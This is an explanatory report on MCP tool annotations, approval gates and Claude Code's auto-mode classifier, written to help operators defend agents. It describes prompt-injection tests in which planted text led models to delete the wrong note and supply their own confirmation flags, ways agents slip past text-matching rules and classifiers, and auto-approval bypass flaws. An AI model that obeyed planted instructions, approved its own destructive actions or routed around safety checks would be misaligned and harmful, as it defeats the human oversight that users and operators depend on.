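The session rule depends on whether each tool accesses private data, reads from outside, or sends data outside. MCP's current annotations can't supply these three facts, because no field covers private data and `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish reading from sending. The Model Context Protocol project mentions a possible policy that blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. Because `search_tickets` is open-world, this policy would block ticket searches as well as emails after a single customer lookup.

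Proposals to fill the gaps include `egressHint`, for tools that can send data out, and `reversibleHint`, for tools whose effects can be undone, both described in a post by Model Context Protocol (2026). `reversibleHint` would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently.

SEP-1913, written by contributors from GitHub and OpenAI, would label the results of calls as well as the tools. A server could mark returned data as private, give it a low, medium or high sensitivity, and record where it came from. Each item in a list of search results could have its own marks. The host would carry the marks through the session much as it carries *K*. Sensitivity could rise but never fall, and if a yes-or-no mark such as "private" applied to any item, it would apply to the whole.

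Labelling results instead of tools could reduce the number of approval prompts. With a label on the tool, every search has to count as untrusted because some searches return strangers' text. With labels on results, the server could mark a search as trusted if it returned only notes written by the company's own staff, and *K* would stay as it was. But a wrong label on a result would be a new kind of false safe. If the server marked a customer's message as a staff note, the gate would let the next email go out unchecked.

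A new field also has to change what a host does. Jonathan Hefner, who helps maintain MCP, couldn't see how an early draft of another proposal, SEP-1984, would do so. The table applies this test to the fields described above:

| Proposed field | What a host could do with it |
|---|---|
| Private or sensitive data | Add "private" to the session's record |
| Untrusted source | Add "untrusted" to the record |
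| `egressHint` | Check the record before running the call |
| `reversibleHint` | Run an action that can be undone, and ask about one that can't |
| Source of the data | Name the source in the approval prompt |
| Medium sensitivity, as distinct from high | Nothing, unless the host has a separate rule for it |

Most of these fields pass in principle, but it is less certain that hosts would use them, since they make little use of the fields they already have. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reported that no MCP host let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in approval prompts. It also reported that developers of autonomous agents prefer sandboxes to confirmations, while large organizations want more annotations than exist.

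WebMCP, a related standard that lets websites offer tools to agents in a browser, has already adopted similar fields. It is available as a trial from Chrome version 149 (Chrome for Developers, 2026). Under its guidance for websites, `untrustedContentHint` marks output that needs extra scrutiny, and `consequentialHint` marks actions such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask for confirmation (Chrome for Developers, 2026). `consequentialHint` would cover `issue_refund`, which MCP's advice on additive actions leaves out.

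WebMCP's handling of untrusted content is weaker than a session rule, though. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises agent developers to mark off the untrusted text and instruct the model to treat it as data. This makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but it doesn't change which later calls need approval.

### Where the proposals stand

Neither the proposed MCP fields nor `tools/resolve` are part of the standard. SEP-1862 dates from November 2025 and became a draft in February 2026, after someone agreed to sponsor it. An automated notice later recorded that the sponsor had been inactive for 18 days. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists SEP-1862, SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 as drafts. The charter's discussion group can make recommendations but can't change the specification. In late November 2026, the group's Model Context Protocol page still listed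 whether annotations should vary between calls, and whether results should have them, as open questions.

The July 2026 specification includes neither `tools/resolve` nor the new fields, and in late November the Model Context Protocol index of accepted and final proposals contained none of the three drafts. The next release is due on 30 March 2027. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, proposals must be final about two and a half months earlier, in mid-January. The roadmap's priorities don't mention these proposals. They do include work on "primitive annotations", but those describe the intended audience and priority of content, not its risk. Proposals outside the priorities can still succeed, but they wait longer and must meet a higher standard.

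In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 submitted an experimental Python library that lets servers declare that data is medical, financial or personal, or contains credentials. The repository for such work, Model Context Protocol's *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026), was still very small in June. Under Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, experimental work can change at any time, so a company that builds on it should pin the version it uses.

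The company doesn't have to wait for any of this, because it runs both the host and the servers. MCP tools already have a field, `_meta`, where developers can store information under names they choose. The company could use it to record whether each tool returns private data, returns outside text or sends data out, and write its gate to use those entries. This would work only within the company's own system, because other companies' hosts would ignore the entries. The Model Context Protocol project recommends this kind of trial before anyone proposes a new annotation, since it shows whether a host acts on the field.

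## Whose label to trust, and what to do when there is none

The company can label its own eight tools because it runs both the host and the servers. Suppose it now connects the agent to a delivery firm's server so the agent can answer questions about late parcels. The firm's developers annotated five of the server's eleven tools as read-only and two as making only non-destructive changes, and left the other four without annotations. The permission gate needs a label for all eleven, but nobody at the company has seen the code.

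### Who can supply a label

Five parties could supply the labels, and each has information that the others lack.

| Who labels | Has good information about | Often lacks information about | Gain from a lenient label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's author | What the code does | The customer's data and other tools | Fewer prompts, so the product feels smoother |
| Host's maker | The host's built-in tools and its gate | Other people's servers | Fewer interruptions than in a rival host |
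| Operator, who runs the agent | Credentials, data and the other tools in use | The code of remote tools | Less staff time spent on prompts |
| Registry or app directory | How a server compares with many others | How each customer has set it up | More listings for less reviewing |
| The agent's own model | The task and the arguments of the call | Anything outside its context | The task finishes without a wait |

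The operator usually bears the loss when a label is wrong. If the agent sends a customer's parcel to the wrong city, the operator has to apologize and pay for a replacement, while the developer who annotated the tool may never hear about it. That is a good reason for the operator's label to override all others, as long as the operator has examined the tool, but often nobody has. The Model Context Protocol project observed in March 2026 that most hosts treat installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it. An operator who clicks "install" may therefore have approved eleven tools without reading about any of them.

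Any of these incentives can affect an honest developer. Someone who runs the same tool all day while testing it will start to see the approval prompts as pointless long before the tool harms a customer.

The agent's own model is the worst choice of labeller. Its context contains the task and the exact arguments, but may also contain planted instructions, and if the model sets its own labels, the gate no longer provides an outside check.

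### The dispute over hints that nobody can verify

Before annotations joined the MCP standard in March 2025, its designers argued over how much to trust a server's description of its own tools. According to the Model Context Protocol project, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but wondered how a host could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer wanted hosts to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title.

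As a compromise, the specification calls the annotations "hints", requires hosts to treat them as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, and lets each host decide how much to rely on them. The Model Context Protocol project lists the 28 July 2026 revision as current, and its page on tools keeps the requirement.

The compromise is sound, but it leaves the difficult decision of which servers to trust to people who may have little information. Trusting a server's author also isn't enough. The company trusted its own employee, who labelled `run_report` safe after reading its name. An honest author can be wrong about the code, or understand the code but not know what the customer's credentials permit.

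Spahr-Summers's question has a partial answer, because one kind of false label is much more harmful than the other. If a stranger's server wrongly labels a tool destructive, the user sees a needless prompt, but if it wrongly labels a tool read-only, a harmful call may run unchecked. A host can therefore let an untrusted annotation add a check but never remove one. Under Hosmer's proposal, the host would lose the warnings as well.

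The benefit is modest because MCP already treats an unannotated tool as destructive by default. A warning matters mainly when a broader rule would otherwise let the call run, for example if the user has allowed everything on a server.

### The OpenClaw flaw

A client for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, used unverified claims as risk labels. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw ACP client has permission auto-approval bypass via untrusted tool metadata* (2026), the client could approve a call automatically because the request declared the call to be of a harmless kind, or because the tool's name resembled that of a reading tool.

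With the fix released in version 2026.2.23, the client approves a call automatically only if it can match the tool to a trusted identifier from OpenClaw's own core set. It no longer uses the declared kind to decide on permission, and it limits automatic reads to the working directory. The developers also tightened the checks on tool names and added tests for both errors.

One repair wasn't enough. A month later, GitHub's *OpenClaw's Conflicting Tool Identity Hints Bypass Dangerous-Tool Prompting* (2026) reported that different parts of a request could identify the tool differently, and that the client might rely on the wrong one and skip the prompt. Since version 2026.3.22, the client has failed closed in such cases, which means that it withholds automatic approval when it can't complete the check. (To fail open is to proceed anyway.)

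An MCP host can make a similar mistake even when nobody has made a false claim. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool's name should be unique only within its server, so two servers can both offer a tool called `search`. The specification doesn't guarantee that servers have different names either. If the company's gate stores labels by tool name alone, a tool on the delivery firm's server could inherit the label of a company tool with the same name. The gate should store each label under both the connection the company configured and the tool's name.

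The list of tools can also change after installation. If the delivery firm adds a twelfth tool, the gate should treat it as unlabelled, even if the company has examined the other eleven.

### What servers declare

Annotations are useful only if developers fill them in, and Trofimov and Novikov counted how many do. They copied the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested a tool list from each of its 9,234 remote endpoints, without calling any tools. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, 98,291 in total, and nearly all the others failed to connect.

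| | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| No annotation | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| At least one of the four fields | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four fields | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The right-hand column is the better guide to ordinary practice. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four fields on every one, mostly from a template. The most common combination in the census (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open-world) covered 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% of those from other publishers. A completed field is therefore weak evidence that a developer thought about the particular tool.

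Most other developers do make some distinctions. Among servers with several tools and at least one annotation, 76.7% used more than one combination.

The census also gives a rough idea of how many tools would run without approval if a host accepted every annotation. Developers marked at least 52.8% of the tools as read-only and another 9.8% as non-destructive but not read-only. Such a host would therefore run at least 62.6% of the tools without asking, or 34.5% if we leave out the largest publisher.

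All these figures describe what developers declare about their tools, not what the tools do. Many developers declare nothing, so the 3.1% is not an estimate of how many tools are destructive. In the 40 repositories whose tools Yao and colleagues listed in full, 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) were destructive. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the samples differ and the 21% includes tools that send messages or run commands. But a host that required approval only for tools declared destructive would clearly miss a great many destructive tools.

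### What app directories check

App directories give developers a stronger reason to annotate their tools, because a missing annotation can keep a product out of the catalogue.

OpenAI requires developers to mark a tool as read-only if it only retrieves or lists data and changes nothing outside the conversation. They must explicitly mark tools that take write or destructive actions, such as posting or sending, so a tool that sends email must be marked. Tools that deal with external systems or publish content also need the open-world field. OpenAI says incorrect or missing labels are a common cause of rejection, and its app guidelines have asked developers to justify each annotation in detail when they submit.

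In *MCP submission still blocked* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that the submission form wouldn't proceed unless every tool had an explicit true or false for three of the four fields. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, on the same forum, another developer quotes a rejection saying that some annotations did not appear to match the tool's behaviour. So at least some reviews check more than whether the fields are present, although the post doesn't explain how the reviewer established what the tool did.

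Anthropic has similar rules. Every tool in its directory needs a title and the applicable hint, either read-only for tools that only read data or destructive for tools that modify or delete it. These hints "determine auto-permissions in Claude", and a read-only tool can run without confirmation for each call. The server author's annotation therefore becomes the risk label, and Anthropic's review is the main safeguard against a wrong one.

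That review has limits. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* lists missing annotations as the most common reason for delay or rejection, at 30% of rejections. A program can detect a missing annotation far more easily than a false one. Anthropic (2026) reviews listed software at submission and afterwards, but warns on its directory page that verification "isn't a security audit". The catalogue includes community connectors alongside the verified ones.

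A tool like `run_report` would be a good test of such a review. If a tool accepts free-form queries, Anthropic requires its description to name or link to the API it queries. A reviewer can then look up which operations are possible, but the agent can still attempt all of them.

Stacklok (2026), a company with its own curated registry of MCP servers, argues that a registry should also check each annotation against the source code. Customers could then act on annotations from the registry and keep the cautious defaults for everything else. This is sensible because one careful review could serve thousands of customers. But Stacklok has a product to sell, and it describes the check as a "natural next step" in one part of its article and as already done in another. A customer should ask which tools and versions the registry has checked. Even a correct check of the code wouldn't cover the customer's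 own credentials.

### Whether the server asks before a destructive call

If nobody has labelled the delivery firm's tools reliably, a person might still be able to stop a destructive call. The host can ask the user before it forwards the call. The server can also ask, but only if the host supports elicitation, the MCP feature that lets a server send a question for the host to show the user.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao and colleagues examined both routes. For the servers, they started with 17,554 public code repositories from the official registry, took the 200 with the most stars and drew 800 at random from the rest. Their search program flagged 1,995 tools as possibly destructive. From the 1,895 they had not used to develop the program, they selected 366 for closer study, making sure to include the rarer forms of confirmation. Language models then read each tool's code, classified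 269 tools as destructive and recorded what confirmation each of these required by default.

The models seem to code confirmations reliably. Two people checked 60 tools and agreed with the models' category for 58. The models also gave the right answer for all 24 tools in copied repositories, 20 of which the researchers had altered, and for 30 servers written as tests.

Because the search program missed most destructive tools, the researchers added those found in the 40 fully listed repositories and weighted the results to represent all 17,554.

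| Confirmation required by the server | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| None, and no destructive annotation | 70% |
| None, but annotated as destructive | 20% |
| A flag or token that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| A question to the user, but the tool runs anyway if the host can't show it | 0.2% |
| An answer from a person, without which the tool refuses | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools therefore have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). The split between the top two rows is much less certain. The interval for the 70% runs from 43% to 88%, because a few repositories with many tools strongly influence it.

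Even servers that use elicitation often let the call through when they can't ask the user. The researchers found 168 destructive tools, in 19 of the 1,000 repositories, that ask the user by default. If the host can't show the question, 100 of them accept a flag from the model instead, 30 run anyway and only 38 refuse.

Some developers leave out or weaken their own check because they expect the host to have one. The instructions for a server that controls the mapping program QGIS explain that it skips confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". ("Client" here means the host.)

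### Whether the host asks

That expectation is usually wrong for the hosts in the study. Yao and colleagues chose 41 popular open-source hosts, of which 25 are applications and 16 are software development kits (SDKs), libraries for building agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host's code does with an ordinary MCP call under default settings. A second agent from another company independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

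Only seven of the 41 hosts ask the user before ordinary calls. OpenAI's Codex CLI decides from the annotations, and another host uses a classifier. The other 32, including 16 of the 25 applications and every SDK, have no approval step by default. Annotating a tool as destructive made no difference for 39 hosts, because they either asked anyway or didn't ask at all.

The SDKs' developers can reasonably argue that approval belongs in the finished application. Twelve of the 16 SDKs offer an approval option or a place to insert a check before each call. But an application developer who doesn't know that the option is off will ship a product without an approval step.

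The sample consists of well-known open-source projects, so 32 of 41 isn't an estimate for all hosts. In a broader count of MCP applications on GitHub, cited in the study, Majeed and colleagues found a blocking approval step in 37.2%. That is close to the 36% of applications here (9 of 25) that have either a rule or a classifier.

### Confirmation flags that the model sets itself

A confirmation flag is an argument, such as `confirm=true`, that a tool requires before it will act. The model writes the arguments, so it can supply the confirmation itself, and the flag is not a reliable safeguard.

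Yao and colleagues tested this with a small server that stored notes in memory and had a tool for deleting them. The user asked an agent to list the notes and delete one old draft, but the list contained a planted instruction to delete a different note. They ran five low-cost models through four SDKs with default approval settings, for 240 runs per model.

| Server's protection | Attempts to delete the other note | Successful deletions |
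|---|---|---|
| Destructive annotation only | 180 | 180 |
| Flag, which the planted text didn't mention | 169 | 127 |
| Flag, which the planted text mentioned | 175 | 172 |

The annotation stopped no attempts because none of the SDKs acted on it. The flag stopped 45 of 344 attempts (13%). In most cases where the planted text didn't mention the flag, the model still set it, using information from the tool's schema or the server's refusal.

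The number of runs in which the wrong note was deleted varied greatly by model but little by SDK. GPT-4o-mini deleted it in 215 of its 240 runs, Qwen3.7-Flash in 153, Mistral Small in 101, Gemma 4 in 10 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none. That makes 479 deletions in 960 runs for the four models that followed the instruction at all, or 479 in 1,200 for all five.

These runs show that a flag isn't a person's approval. They don't measure how often such deletions happen in real use, because the researchers planted an instruction every time and used no expensive models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the clearest example of a model setting the flag on its own, because the planted text never misled it. When it deleted the note the user had asked it to delete, it filled in the flag like any other argument, setting it on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for confirmation.

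### What different defaults would change

To find out which side could close the gap, Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out whether anything would require a person's approval before the tool ran. In 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications, nothing would require approval.

The 60.7% figure depends heavily on the choice of applications. Sixteen of the 25 applications, or 64%, have no approval step, and the servers' own checks lower the unapproved share by only about three points. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, coded from their documentation, the share fell to 47.5%. That is almost exactly the share expected if no pairs with those seven ran unapproved (60.7 × 25 / 32 = 47.4).

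The researchers then recalculated the shares under three defaults. The table gives the results for the 25 applications. "Harmless" tools are those the search program flagged but the models judged non-destructive.

| Default | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses destructive tool | User has to approve harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host shows the servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
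| Every host asks, unless the annotation marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Showing the servers' questions achieves little because so few servers ask any. Making every tool refuse removes all the unapproved calls but would leave most applications unable to use most destructive tools. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the user would approve the call in the host and the server would still refuse it, because the server can't detect that approval. The researchers suggest letting a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that servers need to refuse only when nobody has been asked.

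The best option is for hosts to ask for approval before running any tool that isn't annotated as read-only or non-destructive. This would add a prompt for 553 of every 1,000 pairs with a destructive tool, but also for 501 of every 1,000 pairs with a harmless one.

Needless prompts could be much more common in daily use, because the study counts pairs rather than calls. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls to harmless tools for each call to a destructive one, and its calls are spread evenly over the pairs. The new default would then add about 45 needless prompts for each destructive call that it newly checks (50 × 0.501 / 0.553). People who see that many may stop reading them.

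The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools with a safe annotation and no effective check by the server. Some of these annotations may be right. The human check of the labels showed that the models sometimes labelled a reversible action, such as renaming a project, as destructive. If the same pattern holds across the sample, about 12% of the tools labelled destructive are not. A developer who marks a renaming tool as non-destructive may be right, although marking it as read-only would still be wrong.

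Other annotations in the 5.4% may follow MCP's advice on additive operations and still be dangerous. That advice allows a developer to mark an email tool as non-destructive, but the study counts sending a message as destructive.

The 5.4% figure also seems too low, because it covers only the minority of destructive tools that the search program flagged. The program treated a destructive annotation as one warning sign, so it was more likely to miss tools falsely annotated as safe. When the researchers added the missed tools, the unapproved share across all 41 hosts rose to at least 10.6%. This is a minimum because the program never found some of these tools, so their annotations are unknown. The calculation assumes that they have none and would therefore produce a prompt, so any with a safe annotation would raise the share.

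A stricter default would require approval for every tool not annotated as read-only, even if it is labelled non-destructive. The email tool would then need approval, but users would see more prompts. A destructive tool that its developer had marked as read-only would still run without approval.

### A rule for unlabelled and untrusted tools

For a tool that the operator didn't write, the gate can use this rule:

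1. If the operator has examined the current version of the tool, use the operator's label.
2. If not, but someone the operator trusts has checked the server's annotations against its code, accept "read-only" and ignore "non-destructive".
3. In all other cases, ask for approval. An unverified annotation can add a check but can't remove one.
4. If the gate can't match the call to exactly one known tool, treat the tool as unlabelled.
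5. If approval is necessary and nobody can give it, refuse the call.

None of this matters unless the host has a working approval gate. If the company built its host with one of the SDKs in the study, someone has to turn on approval or write the code that checks for it.

Step 2 determines only whether the tool may change things. A read-only tool on someone else's server still receives the arguments of every call, so the session rule for outward tools also applies to it. Until the operator knows otherwise, the gate should also treat the tool's results as private and untrusted.

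The last step is the easiest to get wrong, because developers often run agents overnight or on a schedule, when nobody is there to answer. In the study's tests, Codex CLI refused the deletion when it ran without a user. Crush, another coding agent, asks for approval in interactive use but approves calls automatically when it runs without a user. Refusing can leave the task half finished. The agent can limit this by continuing with the parts that need no approval and leaving a list of refused calls for the morning.

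Under the rule, all eleven tools on the delivery firm's server need approval at first, including the five annotated as read-only. If the agent calls them 120 times a day and each approval takes ten seconds, staff spend 20 minutes a day on prompts. If two parcel-tracking tools account for 110 of those calls and examining both takes three hours, removing their prompts would save that much time in about ten days. The other nine tools produce ten prompts a day between them, so it may never be worth examining them just to save time.

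The company can't read the remote code, so it can't fully examine the tools. It can ask the delivery firm for an access token that permits only tracking, and use a test account to confirm that the token can't reroute or cancel a parcel. If the firm offers no such token, the company's only evidence that the tracking tools change nothing is the annotation, and it should keep requiring approval before an agent runs them.

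## Using a model to judge each call

If every unlabelled tool needs approval, a person has to answer the prompts. A host can instead have a second model judge calls, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026, according to @IT, a Japanese trade publication. Risk labels still matter in such a system because they determine which calls the second model judges.

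### Which calls reach the classifier

As Anthropic described the design in 2026, auto mode sorts calls into three tiers:

1. Built-in tools that can't modify anything run at once, as do calls that match the user's own allow rules.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because developers can review them through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to the classifier.

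A false safe in the first two tiers never reaches the classifier, so the classifier's accuracy makes no difference to it.

The second tier treats all project edits as safe, although the harm an edit can do depends on the file. Version control can restore a file only if somebody saved the earlier version and notices the change. An edit can also have the same effect as a command the classifier would have judged. In the stress test by Ji, Li and colleagues, agents often changed files directly when the command-line program they expected was missing. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of that test, counts 93 such changes, or 36.8% of all actions that changed something.

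The first tier depends partly on rules that users wrote to avoid approval prompts. Claude Code sets aside the broadest of these when auto mode starts, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier. Anthropic based its list of rules to set aside on real-world usage and calls it inevitably incomplete. Many programs can start other programs, and users can install or write new ones at any time, so this list has the same weakness as a list of forbidden commands.

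Narrow rules stay in force, but they can also allow too much. Anthropic's configuration guide warns that a narrow rule may let through a destructive argument, such as a script path or an option that the user didn't anticipate. An optional setting, `classifyAllShell`, suspends all shell allow rules in auto mode and sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, so commands take longer. Project edits still run without a check.

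Users can also add protection by writing rules that forbid a call or require a prompt, which take effect before the classifier. The guide recommends a centrally managed deny rule for anything that must never run, since no user request or classifier setting can override it. But these rules match text, so a rule for commands that begin with `git push` misses the same operation if the agent puts an option between the two words.

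### What the classifier reads and how it decides

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get a call approved, and instructions planted in a web page or file don't reach the classifier directly. A separate program scans results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

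The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic included the explanations and results. It had the fewest misses when given only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

However, the classifier can't check where an argument came from. If a user never mentioned a particular job number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a query or made it up. A support agent would run into this problem constantly, because most order numbers and addresses come from tickets and customer records. A company that copied the design would have to give the classifier some facts, such as which customer opened the ticket, from a source the agent can't alter.

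The decision has two stages. In the first, the classifier is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers only yes or no. If it flags the call, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding. The default rules cover more than twenty kinds of action, including mass deletion, disabling logs and sending data to a service the user never named.

Users can lift some of these blocks by specifically asking for the action. According to Anthropic, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Other blocks apply whatever the user asks. If the classifier gives no usable answer, Claude Code denies the call.

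After a denial, the agent can look for another approach. If it gets three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to the user. An unattended run has no user to ask, so the process ends.

An agent can also delegate part of its task to a second agent. The second agent's tool calls then look fully authorized, because the first agent's instructions take the place of a user's message. The classifier therefore checks the assignment before the second agent starts, while it can still compare it with the user's request. It checks again when the second agent returns its work, in case that agent followed planted instructions.

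### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of calls.

| Calls tested | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous calls that the first stage had flagged.

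The 17% corresponds to 9 misses in 52 actions, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The interval also doesn't account for how the actions were selected. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier might also be more likely to miss those.

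The figure for data leaks is more precise, with an interval of about 4% to 7%. But the attempts were synthetic, so the interval doesn't show how well the classifier would catch leaks in real work.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

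A classifier could make the same mistake with the deletion through `run_report`. The supervisor asked for a count "without duplicates", and a classifier might detect that the query deletes hundreds of tickets but still treat those words as permission. A read-only database account would prevent the deletion however anyone interpreted the request.

### What the rates mean for 10,000 calls

Suppose the classifier judges 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous. If it misses 17% of the dangerous calls and blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 8 dangerous calls, lets 2 through and blocks 40 harmless ones. Only about one block in six is correct, despite the low false-alarm rate.

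The number of dangerous calls is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Dangerous calls in 10,000 | Correctly blocked | Missed | Harmless calls blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

Of 10 dangerous calls, between 1 and 3 would get through on average, given the uncertainty in the miss rate. The first stage alone would miss fewer than one, but it would block about 850 harmless calls. Adding the second stage would avoid roughly 810 of those blocks but let through about one more dangerous call.

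Forty wrong blocks are tolerable in auto mode because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. If the company sent every block to a person instead, that person would get 48 prompts, 40 of them about harmless calls. That is far fewer than 10,000 prompts, but a reviewer who sees mostly harmless calls may start approving by habit.

The arithmetic covers only the calls that the classifier judges. Any dangerous calls through tools wrongly labelled safe would come on top.

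### Harm that the command doesn't reveal

Outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues stress-tested auto mode on 128 scenarios with ambiguous permissions, and it missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, according to BestHub. This is much higher than Anthropic's 17% but doesn't contradict it. The researchers deliberately made the permissions unclear, which is where the classifier is worst at judging consent, and they counted project edits that the classifier didn't check. The result is more useful as a warning about vague instructions than as an estimate of the error rate in ordinary work.

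*Shall We Approve?* tested a different weakness, that a harmless-looking command can run harmful code. The researchers used the official Claude Code program but replaced its models, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier. Their results are therefore better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product customers use.

In SABER, a set of 682 tasks that each pair a development request with a possible harm, 14.8% of auto mode's runs ended in harm. In YoloFS-Ext, a set of 102 tasks that hide the harm inside a program the user asks the agent to run, 62.7% of runs ended in harm. In one task, the user asked the agent to run a deployment program that also overwrote a source file. Because the command matched the request exactly, its text gave the classifier no reason to block it.

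The researchers' alternative, CAPER, judges what a command has done instead of what it appears to do:

1. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated environment with networking turned off).
2. It runs the command there and holds back the output.
3. It writes a short report of the files changed, the connections attempted and any secrets read.
4. A model compares the report with the user's task. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the result, and if not, it restores the snapshot.

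The researchers also replaced auto mode's classifier with CAPER, keeping the same agent and judging model. The share of SABER runs that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On the YoloFS-Ext tasks, where the harm is hidden, it fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

Each dangerous task in YoloFS-Ext also had a safe twin, with the same request and command but harmless code. In a separate comparison outside Claude Code, the judging model blocked 61.8% of the twins when it had no report. Asking a model to predict the effects reduced the harm, but the same share of twins was still blocked. A prediction can raise a suspicion but rarely gives the model enough evidence to dismiss it. When the judging model had the observed effects, it blocked only 1.0% of the twins.

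CAPER handles only shell commands, and it can restore only files inside the container. It can't test an email or a payment first, because the test would actually send it. A program could also detect the sandbox and delay its harmful actions. The researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the method.

The company could use the same idea for `run_report` by running each query inside a database transaction, which keeps changes provisional until a final step. The judging model would then see that the query would delete 300 tickets, and could cancel the deletion.

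### How carefully people approve calls

Auto mode replaces a person, so its error rates matter mainly in comparison with a person's. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, then put the figure at 97% in August 2026.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of prompts. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read some requests more closely than others. But a user may reject a plan because they want a different approach.

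The test with 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's August report gives better evidence, because the right answer to a planted command is known. A research vendor recruited the testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. They worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving the command had no effect, and the vendor recorded each answer.

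The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often each caught something the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If these inattentive testers had reviewed the commands that auto mode allowed, the total caught would have risen only from 937 to 943.

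Fatigue seems to be part of the reason. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But even the early rate is low, so shorter sessions alone wouldn't make people reliable.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study a week before it began making auto mode the default. It doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers and the classifier blocked, and a reviewer who blocks everything would score 100% on dangerous commands. It also doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If the study reused a few, the 1,053 trials are a much weaker test of the classifier than of the people. The commands were also obviously dangerous, and Willison points out that auto mode still let 11% of them through.

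Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Here nobody assigned users to a mode, so people may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. A model graded the harm, and the sample came only from accounts that had opted in to data use.

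### Outside evidence on people and on auto mode

Other researchers have tested people and the classifier separately. To test the classifier, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

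*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap small enough to be chance. The share was higher among developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much developers used agents. Warning staff about accidents may therefore not be enough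 to make them read the prompts.

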